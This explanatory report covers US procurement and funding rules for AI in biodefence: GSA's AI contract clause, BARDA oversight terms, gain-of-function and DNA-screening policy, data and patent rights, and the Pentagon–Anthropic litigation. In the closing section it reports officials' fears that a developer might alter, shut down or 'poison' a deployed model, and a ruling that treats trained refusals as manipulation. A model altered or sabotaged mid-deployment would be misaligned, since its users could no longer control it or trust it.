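The clause requires the contractor to pass on the relevant duties, known as flow-downs, to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the AI, to the extent that the subcontractor handles Government Data. The contractor must use best efforts to investigate these subcontractors before and during the work, and can rely partly on their written attestations and existing security audits. It remains responsible for implementing the clause.

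Contractors do not have to pass on the provisions about foreign origin, ownership or control for open-source LLM components or for a "Fully Open Model", which GSA defines as one whose architecture, parameters, code and datasets are all public. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters but keep the training code and data private.

The developer keeps its underlying model and anything it created before the contract or independently of it. The government owns its data and any "Custom Developments" the vendor creates specifically for it, such as a version of the model fine-tuned on an agency's records. The vendor must also assign to the government its rights in improvements derived from Government Data. In the final text, GSA added an exception for "general capability gains" that neither incorporate nor reveal those data (Mondaq, 2026). Without that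 exception, a developer might have worried that a lesson learned on one federal contract would give the government a claim on part of its main product.

The government may suspend its use of the model at any time. When the contract ends, the vendor must help move the data to another service in an open or standard format, then permanently delete its own copies and document the deletion. This includes backups, search indexes and fine-tuned weights unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. An agency could therefore pay to have a model tuned to its outbreak reports, own the tuned weights and still lose them when the contract ends. Even if the agency keeps the weights, it may need a further licence to run them, because the developer still owns the base model.

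If the government terminates a contract for cause (because the vendor failed to meet its obligations), it can charge the vendor for the cost of decommissioning the system. GSA caps this charge at 25% of the value of the affected order, so on a $2 million order the vendor would owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning.

### How the terms changed from March to September

GSA published three main versions of the clause. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also mentions that it was circulated earlier, in January. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general and was by far the most favourable to the government. GSA released a revised draft for comment on 17 June, held a listening session in July, and received more than 75 comments over the summer.

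| Term | March draft | June draft | September clause | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes Government Data, with some exceptions | LLM must be a material feature, and data must go directly into it or come out of it | Vendors that use AI only internally |
| Foreign systems | Banned, including components | Vendor must maximise use of US systems | US preference kept, with disclosure of changes made for foreign governments | Vendors with foreign or open-source components |
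| Licence to use the model | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower | A licence to use the LLM | Developers with limits on use |
| Conflict with vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, subject to law and mandatory clauses | Government |
| Supply chain | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Four defined roles, each with its own companion clause | Duties follow Government Data | Developers that never receive the data |
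| Security incidents | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles the data | Incidents affecting the contracted LLM that may affect the data | Vendors with long supply chains |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Vendor must ensure that the model follows them | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity | Vendors, and critics of political tests |
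| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time | Government |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order | Vendors |

Vendors won most of these changes, but the government kept its position on conflicting terms and widened its power to suspend. That wider power is arguably worth more to the agency than the neutrality language it gave up, because the agency can now stop using a model without first proving that something is wrong with it.

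The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although GSA added that this did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. Many developers train a model to refuse certain requests and also use separate filters to block them. On a plain reading, the trained refusals could have stayed, but the vendor might have had to switch off a filter that blocked a lawful question about enhancing a virus. The draft allowed the parties to renegotiate the licence in an individual order.

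Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft appeared soon after the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", a dispute covered later. By June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, GSA had narrowed the sweeping licence. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower grant in its comments (PSC (2026)). For the final clause, Legal 500 describes only a licence to use the LLM. Neither Legal 500 nor FedScoop's account of the September changes reports GSA restoring the broad purpose or the ban on refusals.

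The final GSA clause overrides the vendor's terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. Standard federal terms for commercial products include an order of precedence, which determines which part of a contract applies when two parts conflict. In March GSA placed its clause in the top tier of that order and made it override the policies and commercial agreements of the vendor and its suppliers. The final text keeps this precedence rule, but GSA added that the clause supplements the standard commercial terms without replacing them, and that applicable law and mandatory contract clauses still apply.

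A developer's list of forbidden uses is now more likely to remain in force than it was in March. Under the precedence rule, the clause overrides a vendor's term only where the two conflict, and a ban on designing pathogens does not obviously conflict with a plain licence to use the model. The agency could still create a conflict by describing the forbidden task in its order. Both sides would be wise to agree on the permitted uses in writing before they sign.

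### An outbreak model bought through a reseller

Suppose a federal health agency wants a model to read 3,000 clinic reports a week and pick out unusual clusters of illness. It places a $400,000 order with a reseller under a GSA contract, and the reseller supplies access to a model that another company developed and hosts. The clause applies because the model is the main thing the agency is buying and the reports go straight into it. The reseller is the contractor, and the developer counts as a subcontractor because it supplies a service for the contract and handles the reports.

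Before signing, the reseller reads the developer's standard terms and finds that they allow training on customers' prompts. The GSA clause would override those terms in a dispute between the agency and the reseller, but it does not change the reseller's separate agreement with the developer. The reseller therefore has to negotiate with the developer, and needs a different model if the developer refuses to stop training on the prompts. The reseller also collects the developer's security documents and asks whether the developer has changed the model for any foreign government.

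Six months later, the developer announces on a Monday that it will retire the model. The reseller has until the following Monday to tell the agency, and must also give 30 days' notice before replacing the model. The reseller should therefore have negotiated a longer notice period with the developer.

Then, on a Friday evening, the developer finds that an intruder has been reading stored prompts. If the 72 hours run from that discovery, the report is due on Monday evening. If the developer waits until Sunday evening to tell the reseller, the reseller has one day left to file it. The reseller can protect itself by requiring the developer to notify it within, say, 12 hours.

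| Duty | Reseller | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Puts the ban into its agreement with the developer | Keeps the reports and answers out of training |
| Storage and separation | Checks the hosting arrangements and obtains any consent | Stores the data in approved services, apart from other customers' data |
| Security incidents | Notifies the agency within 72 hours and sends daily updates | Detects the incident, tells the reseller promptly and preserves the evidence |
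| Model changes | Gives the agency the required notice | Warns the reseller early enough |
| Oversight | Makes sure the agency can reach the records | Builds the summaries and audit trail |
| Foreign influence | Investigates and discloses | Supplies accurate answers |
| End of contract | Arranges the export and documents deletion | Exports the data and deletes every copy |
| Decommissioning after termination for cause | Owes the agency up to $100,000 | Owes whatever its agreement with the reseller provides |

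The reseller bears the legal risk for many things that only the developer can do, and a large developer may have little reason to renegotiate its terms for a $400,000 order. If the agency bought directly from the developer, the developer would bear that risk itself, and the agency would have a direct claim against the company that holds its data.

### Objections and replies

Vendors' most persistent complaint is that the clause overrides their own terms. Federal rules for commercial products try to follow ordinary commercial practice, and suppliers expected to rely heavily on their usual terms. Mondaq predicts that this concern will persist because GSA kept the override. There is a good reason for the override where data are concerned. According to the National Law Review, most commercial AI platforms' standard terms do not prohibit training on customers' data, and many claim the right to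 do it. Without the override, a user who clicked to accept such terms could cancel the clause's ban on training. The override is harder to justify for terms unrelated to data, such as a developer's rules against misuse.

BSA, a software trade association, asked GSA to limit the clause mainly to LLM developers. In its comments on the June draft, BSA argued that service providers would probably be unable to comply unless they built and ran custom systems for the government. PSC considered the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish a file and may never know who downloads it. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia suggested, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that approach. A company that only publishes weights does not receive the agency's reports, so the contractor should have nothing to pass on to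 it. BSA got less of what it wanted, because service providers that handle the reports are still covered.

PSC also asked for a phased timetable. GSA left three weeks between issuing the clause and putting it into effect, which is short for a reseller with dozens of suppliers. A GSA spokesperson quoted in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) said the agency was reducing duplicative burdens and making the terms more commercially workable. The reuse of FedRAMP reports supports that claim, but it mainly helps companies that already have FedRAMP authorisation, which a small biology firm may lack. The data company Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw many improvements but thought several parts could still deter technology companies from selling to the government.

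Public-interest critics worry more about political pressure on what models say. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that the government should test models for bias. But she objects to testing for "unsolicited ideological content", because the phrase could mean different things to different people and might become a pretext for rejecting a vendor. In public health, for example, an accurate answer about vaccines or masks can sound ideological to an official who dislikes it.

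Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology shares some of this concern. He told Will that the duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity could still let an official try to pressure a vendor. However, he considers the final text a better balance, because GSA's extensive cuts to the earlier language leave less room for political use. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, says GSA could not drop the subject entirely while the president's order remains in force. Vendors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, though the clause no longer lists them. The critics' worry therefore seems justified, but it now concerns how officials use a vague testing power more than what vendors must promise.

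### What it leaves out for biodefence

The clause binds only companies that sell through GSA's contracting. A health agency that orders a chatbot from the Schedule will receive these protections. BARDA's agreements with drug developers, DARPA's prizes and NIH's grants provide similar protections only if their own terms include them. MeriTalk reports that in October GSA signed a deal with a small company, US AI, that offers agencies pilot projects for one dollar. The low price would not by itself exempt such a pilot from the clause.

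GSA did not write the clause for biology. In March it defined an LLM as a model that generates natural-language responses to prompts. A model that takes a protein's structure and returns amino-acid sequences does not fit that definition, so an agency could buy it without the clause's training ban or incident deadlines. A chat assistant that runs the same protein model on a scientist's instructions would probably be covered, because the final clause includes agentic systems.

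Even for a covered system, the notice duties concern the government's data, breaches of the clause and changes to the model. If an official with a valid login asked the model for help making a virus more transmissible, these duties would not appear to require the developer to tell the agency. An agency that wants to be told about such requests has to require it in its own order.

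## What further duties come with biodefence money?

Companies that take money from BARDA accept much closer supervision than GSA's clause provides. BARDA receives monthly reports, must approve many subcontracts and can inspect the work at two days' notice. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025, adds conditions on dangerous research and on where recipients buy DNA. A recipient that breaks these conditions can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. Officials wrote these terms for laboratories and drug companies. Some also apply to AI developers, but none of the terms described here requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

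### What BARDA writes into its contracts

BARDA agreed to pay the vaccine company Vaxart $9,271,193 to plan a mid-stage trial comparing its COVID-19 vaccine with an mRNA vaccine. Vaxart filed the contract with the US securities regulator after removing some dates and thresholds. The work does not involve AI, but the contract shows in detail how BARDA supervises a company.

BARDA pays a fixed price in instalments, and releases each one only after its officials agree that Vaxart has reached a milestone. The two sides talk every two weeks. Vaxart must send a progress report by the 15th of each month, explaining any difference between planned and actual progress, and a financial report every quarter. It must also keep its cost records open to government auditors. An AI developer could do all of this, though its milestones might be harder to define than the completion of a trial plan, because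 a model can score well on the agreed test and still be useless on a new virus.

Vaxart needs written consent before it signs any subcontract that reimburses costs or pays by the hour, or any fixed-price subcontract above a set size. Consultants count as subcontractors. On the same terms, a model developer might need BARDA's permission to hire a laboratory to test its designs, or a biosecurity specialist to check whether the model could be misused. It would also need consent to replace anyone the contract lists as key personnel, which could be difficult because senior researchers in the industry often change employers.

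BARDA can visit Vaxart's sites, or a subcontractor's, on 48 hours' notice, and can waive the notice when time is short. It may also station an official in the plant, and Vaxart must write a similar right into its subcontracts for experimental or manufacturing work. An AI developer that rents processors from a cloud company would probably have trouble granting similar access, because it does not control the building that houses them.

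Vaxart had 30 days from the award to submit a security plan and 45 days to submit a risk management plan. The second plan covers risks to cost, schedule and performance, and Vaxart must update it every month.

BARDA's newer *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2026), a request for proposals on pandemic influenza vaccines, requires more data. It makes everything the contractor manufactures and all data it generates under the contract "deliverable to the Government". The contractor must also report standard data every month at no separate price. A vaccine maker can tell roughly what the deliverables include, such as batch records and test results. If BARDA used the same wording in an AI contract, it could cover training logs, test scores, every sequence the model proposed and perhaps the trained weights. A developer would want the contract to list the deliverables instead.

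Vaxart's annual report to BARDA must include copies of manuscripts, published or not, and any methods the company developed specifically under the contract. BARDA's development contracts also commonly let the agency review papers and press releases before publication. This review could delay an AI developer's technical report on a new model.

Most rules on dangerous pathogens come from outside the contract. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before they hold listed agents such as anthrax, whoever pays for the work. A company that has only the genome sequences on a computer does not have to register.

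| Duty | Does it reach a developer that only builds models? |
|---|---|
| Progress reports, financial reports and audit | Yes |
| Consent to subcontracts and to changes in key staff | Yes, including outside testers and consultants |
| Site visits and a resident official | Partly: offices are easy to visit, rented data centres are not |
| Security plan | Yes, and BARDA could ask for it to cover model weights |
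| Delivery of data | Yes, with a risk of dispute over logs, outputs and weights |
| Review of publications | Yes, where the contract includes it |
| Reports of inventions | Yes, if the work produces something patentable |
| Approval of human and animal study protocols | Only if the developer also runs studies |
| Drug manufacturing standards and FDA inspections | Only if it also makes or tests a product |
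| Registration to hold dangerous pathogens | Only if it handles the pathogens |

### The conditions in Executive Order 14292

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is harmless, but some makes a pathogen more dangerous. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), issued as Executive Order 14292, defines "dangerous" research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

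The order requires agencies to put four terms into every life-science research contract and grant. The recipient certifies that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous gain-of-function research, or certain risky research abroad, in breach of the order. It agrees that its compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. It accepts that the government may treat a violation by a grant recipient as a violation by the recipient's employer. It also accepts that a violation can end its current funding immediately and make it ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

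The certification covers more than the project the government is funding, so a company with a small BARDA contract and a large private virology programme has to consider both before it signs. It is unclear how much private work would put the company in breach, because the order leaves control of privately funded research mainly to a separate strategy.

The term on payment exposes recipients to the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowledge, and whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Suppose a company certifies that it funds no dangerous gain-of-function research and bills BARDA $2 million, but has been paying a university to do such research. If a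 court treated the full $2 million as the government's loss, the company would owe $6 million before penalties.

A false statement creates liability only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. A company that has agreed in advance that compliance is material can still contest this, but will find it hard. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it so. A company could therefore point to cases in which an agency knew of similar violations and paid anyway.

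### The policy that carries out the order

In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* set out the detailed rules. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for research involving "entities of concern" abroad. It also extends the enforcement terms to cooperative agreements and other transactions, neither of which the order names. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to add the terms to their awards, so many current agreements may not contain them yet.

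Before applying for money, the lead researcher must assess the proposed work and attest to the result in writing. If the work could produce one of the dangerous outcomes, a review committee at the institution assesses the risks and benefits. A single national panel then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers attested that there was no problem. If funded work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop it at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

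"Potential" is a fairly low bar. It covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those technically possible but highly unlikely. Reasonable virologists will disagree about where that line falls, and they will be signing attestations with their institution's funding at stake. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) advises institutions to start preparing before the agencies issue their guidance. Institutions will have to assess all their life-science research, including projects that nobody considers risky.

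The policy counts companies as research institutions, so AI developers may need a committee to review potentially dangerous research even if they do none. One passage requires a committee, with at least five expert members, only for institutions that propose or support such research. Another requires every institution that receives any federal life-science funding to set one up within 180 days. Under the second passage, a twelve-person company with a federal grant to predict protein structures would need a committee. The agencies will have to settle in their guidance which reading applies.

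### Work done only on a computer

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless an entity of concern is involved. This exemption covers developing models and software and using them "to design novel forms of biological agents". The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent designed with the help of a computer, if the work meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research.

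Suppose a team with an NIH grant uses a model to predict which mutations would let a coronavirus escape an existing antibody drug. The team may publish the prediction and use it to design a better antibody. A proposal to build live viruses with those mutations is a proposal to make a virus resistant to treatment, so it needs at least the national panel's review. The team might satisfy the panel by instead testing the mutated surface protein on particles that cannot spread.

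The exception for entities of concern covers all life-science research in a country of concern, and research by listed institutions or people elsewhere outside the United States. The order gives China as its example of such a country. A federally funded developer that pays a laboratory there to help train a protein model could therefore lose its funding, even if nobody handles a pathogen.

An AI developer may also have to sign the enforcement terms even if its own work is permitted. The policy's definition of life-science research includes genomics and bioinformatics, and every award for such research is supposed to include the terms. A company funded to train a model on viral genomes would therefore accept possible liability under the False Claims Act, mostly for laboratory work it has no facilities to do.

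There is a reasonable case for leaving computational work alone. Most of it is harmless, and a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. Requiring a committee to review every analysis of a genome would also slow the countermeasure research that the government wants. But a design file is easy to copy. A laboratory that takes no federal money could build what a federally funded model designed, and the policy only "strongly encourages" such laboratories to adopt similar oversight. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights the White House science office's promise to convene an interagency group on AI and biology. For now, the group is only meant to monitor developments, and the policy gives it no power over developers.

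### Buying DNA from suppliers that screen orders

A design usually becomes physical when somebody orders DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first recommended these checks in 2010 as voluntary good practice, and President Biden later made them a condition of funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records the resulting April 2024 rule that recipients of federal life-science money could buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Executive Order 14292 then required the White House science office to revise or replace that framework within 90 days.

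The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The government will phase in the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and Homeland Security Newswire lists a *Science* article in which biosecurity experts give the rules "tempered praise".

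Recipients of federal life-science funding and their subrecipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same purchasing rule covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These machines must not run a job unless verified screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for working offline.

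The threshold is low enough to cover most AI-designed proteins. Three nucleotides encode each amino acid, so even a small designed protein of 70 amino acids takes 210 nucleotides. A developer that sells only predictions buys no DNA, so this duty does not apply to it. A developer that hires a laboratory to make its designs under a federal award should name certified suppliers in the subcontract, because the laboratory may count as a subrecipient.

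The penalties match those in the order: possible liability under the False Claims Act, loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives a university that depends on federal grants a strong incentive to comply, but it gives no incentive to a private laboratory without them. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, though no rule requires it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of screening, and wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market.

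### Who may use the data and the weights

Other contract terms determine what the government may do with the results. Vaxart's contract uses the standard data clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. That clause has three levels of rights, which depend mainly on who paid for the work. Defence contracts use similar levels and add one for mixed funding.

| Grade | What it usually covers | What the government may do |
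|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Data first produced under the contract | Use, change and publish them for any purpose, and let others do the same |
| Limited rights | Confidential technical data developed at private expense | Use them internally, but not for manufacture, and disclose them only for listed purposes |
| Restricted rights | Software developed at private expense | Run it on agreed computers and keep backups |
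| Government purpose rights (defence contracts) | Data or software developed with both public and private money | Use it for any government purpose, including through other contractors; usually unlimited after five years |
| Commercial licence | Software that the vendor also sells to the public | Whatever the vendor's licence allows, unless federal law conflicts |

Model weights fit these grades badly. The regulation treats software as instructions that make a computer perform operations, together with material such as source code and algorithms. It treats a database as data. A file of weights resembles a database because it is a long list of numbers, but those numbers determine what the program does. A lawyer could argue that weights are software or that they are data, and the classification changes which rights the government gets. Limited rights forbid the government to use the data for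 manufacture, a restriction that makes sense for a drug recipe but has almost no meaning for a model.

Mixed funding is a bigger problem. Suppose a company spends $40 million of its own money training a protein model, and BARDA then pays it $3 million to fine-tune the model on antibody data. If the fine-tuning changes every weight, BARDA could claim unlimited rights in the final file on the grounds that the file is new and BARDA paid for its creation. The company would reply that nearly all the file's value existed before the fine-tuning. No one can mark which parts of the file were privately funded, as they could with the chapters of a technical report. Engineers can sometimes avoid the dispute by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. BARDA could then have broad rights in the adapter and a licence to run the base model.

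Broad rights are of little use to the government if the developer hosts the model and never delivers the file. But some federal contracts have a clause that lets the government order data produced in the work up to three years after it accepts the final delivery. A developer should check for this clause before assuming that anything missing from the list of deliverables is safe. Vaxart's contract also gives the government ownership of any "material/property" generated during the work. That line was probably meant to cover vaccine samples and equipment, but a developer would be unwise to leave it in an AI contract without an exception for model weights.

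Unlimited rights include the right to publish. This benefits taxpayers, who can read the trial reports they paid for. But an agency could also lawfully release the weights of a biological model that could help an attacker, even if the developer would prefer to keep them private. An agency that wants both broad rights and tight security has to write the security terms separately.

### Inventions, and Moderna's patents

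Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a contractor or grantee can normally keep the patent rights to inventions it makes with federal money. In return, the government gets a free, permanent licence to use each invention or have others use it on its behalf. If BARDA funds the invention of an antibody, it can therefore hire another company to make doses for a federal stockpile without paying the inventor for the patent. The government can also "march in" and require the owner to license the invention to others, for example if the owner is not meeting a health need. Agencies have been very reluctant to use this power, and NIH has repeatedly rejected petitions to use it against high drug prices.

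The Act covers an invention if someone conceived it, or first made it work, under the federal agreement. A company might use AI to design an antibody on its own computers, then use BARDA's money to show that it neutralises the virus. The government could well have a licence to that antibody, even though it paid nothing for the design. The Act does not give the government rights to the model's weights, which developers usually protect as trade secrets rather than patent.

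The government can only use rights that it knows about, so contractors must report each invention and state the federal support in the patent. Vaxart has to file invention reports even when it has no inventions, in which case it must write "none".

Moderna's record shows how the duty to disclose federal funding in patents can go unmet. In 2013 DARPA awarded the company up to $25 million to develop messenger RNA medicines that could protect people quickly against new threats. In August 2020 Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, reported that it had found no mention of federal funding in the 126 Moderna patents it checked. The group argued that several of the inventions came from DARPA's project. DARPA said at the time that its awards to Moderna required disclosure, and that it was examining which patents, if any, it had supported.

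A missing statement does not prove that DARPA paid for a given invention, since Moderna also spent large sums of private money on the same technology. But without one, anyone reading the patents during the pandemic would have concluded that the government had no licence, and would have had to compare grants, papers and patents to find out otherwise. A contractor that fails to report an invention to the agency can lose ownership of it. In 2004 a federal appeals court allowed the Army to take ownership of a gas-mask invention from Campbell Plastics, which had not reported it in the way its contract required. The case is well known partly because agencies seldom go that far.

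AI will probably make these disputes harder to resolve. A chemist's notebook records which experiment produced a compound and when, but a model may produce ten thousand candidates in an afternoon, using some weights paid for with public money and some that were not. A developer with federal funding can protect itself by recording which model version and data produced each design it later patents, and who paid for the computing.

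### What an other transaction can change

The Bayh-Dole Act covers contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, but not other transactions. The standard data clauses do not automatically apply to other transactions either. The parties can therefore write ownership terms that suit a model. For example, the agency might receive unlimited rights in the designs and test results, while the developer keeps the weights. A third party could hold a copy of the weights in escrow and release it to the agency if the developer closes or abandons the model. The agreement could also forbid publication and require the agency to store that copy securely.

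This freedom can work against the government, because an agency in a hurry may accept a licence to only the finished product and then be unable to adapt the model or give it to another company in the next outbreak. A small developer may have little freedom, as the bidders for BARDA's Bundibugyo vaccine money did with the consortium's base agreement.

The parties have much less room to negotiate terms on dangerous research. The July 2026 policy explicitly lists other transactions, so a developer that negotiates generous patent terms should still expect to accept the funding penalties and the False Claims Act clause.

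### Does any of this make a developer test its model?

Of the contract terms, BARDA's security plan comes closest to addressing the dangers of the model itself. An official could insist that it cover the theft of weights. But a plan to keep intruders out does not establish what the model can do, or stop an authorised user from asking for something harmful. The risk management plan covers delays, overspending and poor performance, so a model that designs excellent antibodies on time could satisfy it completely even if it is also good at designing toxins.

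Under the July 2026 policy, researchers should consider "informational" and "technological" risks as well as biological ones. If a laboratory project needs review, the mitigation plan can include strict cybersecurity and limits on transferring technology. A review panel could use these measures to protect a model that is part of the project. It cannot do so when the developer does only computational work, even though the model is then the main thing to protect.

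DNA screening gives some protection whatever the model's developer does, because it checks the order and the customer. It works less well if an AI designs a sequence that has a dangerous function but looks unlike anything on the screening list. Under the new rules, NIST will attack screening software to find its weaknesses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to authorise tests specifically against AI-designed sequences. Such tests would measure how well screening works, but the model's developer would still have no duty to evaluate the model.

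An agency that wants such an evaluation has to ask for it in the statement of work, at least until one of the proposals for new conditions on biological models (discussed later) is adopted. BARDA already requires its representative to approve the protocol before a clinical trial can begin. It could likewise withhold approval to train a model on data from dangerous viruses until the developer has submitted a plan for testing the model and securing its weights.

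## Can the government insist on uses that the developer forbids?

A public agency can write duties into its contracts, but a developer may have its own rules about what customers do with its model. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to court over such rules. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow two uses. The government has not made Anthropic drop those restrictions, but it has excluded the company from Pentagon contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. Biology played only a small part in the dispute, but the court's reasoning could also apply to a model that refuses questions about pathogens.

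### From an agreement to a ban

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out most of the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That summer it made awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI.

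Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. The policy let officials use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce this policy by technical means. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and Anthropic could not see the prompts officials entered.

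In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services.

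Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws. No US company had publicly received such a designation before, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist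 of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. AP (2026) reported that the administration then removed the label and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

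The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation it was reviewing by two votes to one.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin was applying section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, because of a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. Congress passed it out of concern that a global technology industry left the military open to attack through the military's suppliers. Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms.

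She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael feared that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the company was a saboteur.

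The D.C. Circuit applied section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes the law as covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" meant something underhand, such as inserting malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. In his view, Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), he called this a "certainty" and accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

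Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required, by two votes to one |
| What the secretary can exclude | Products for national security systems | Products and services from the department's supply chain, including subcontracts |
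| Reach beyond the Pentagon | None | Possible, after an interagency review |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation blocked by a permanent injunction | Designation in force; Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

The different definitions explain why one designation could fail and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed about retaliation. Both cases arose from the same events, but Lin found the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found it was responding to a rejected contract term. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow FASCSA's advance procedures as harmless.

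The courts described one incident differently. According to Steptoe, the majority relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned Claude's use in an operation, but the company did nothing to stop it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

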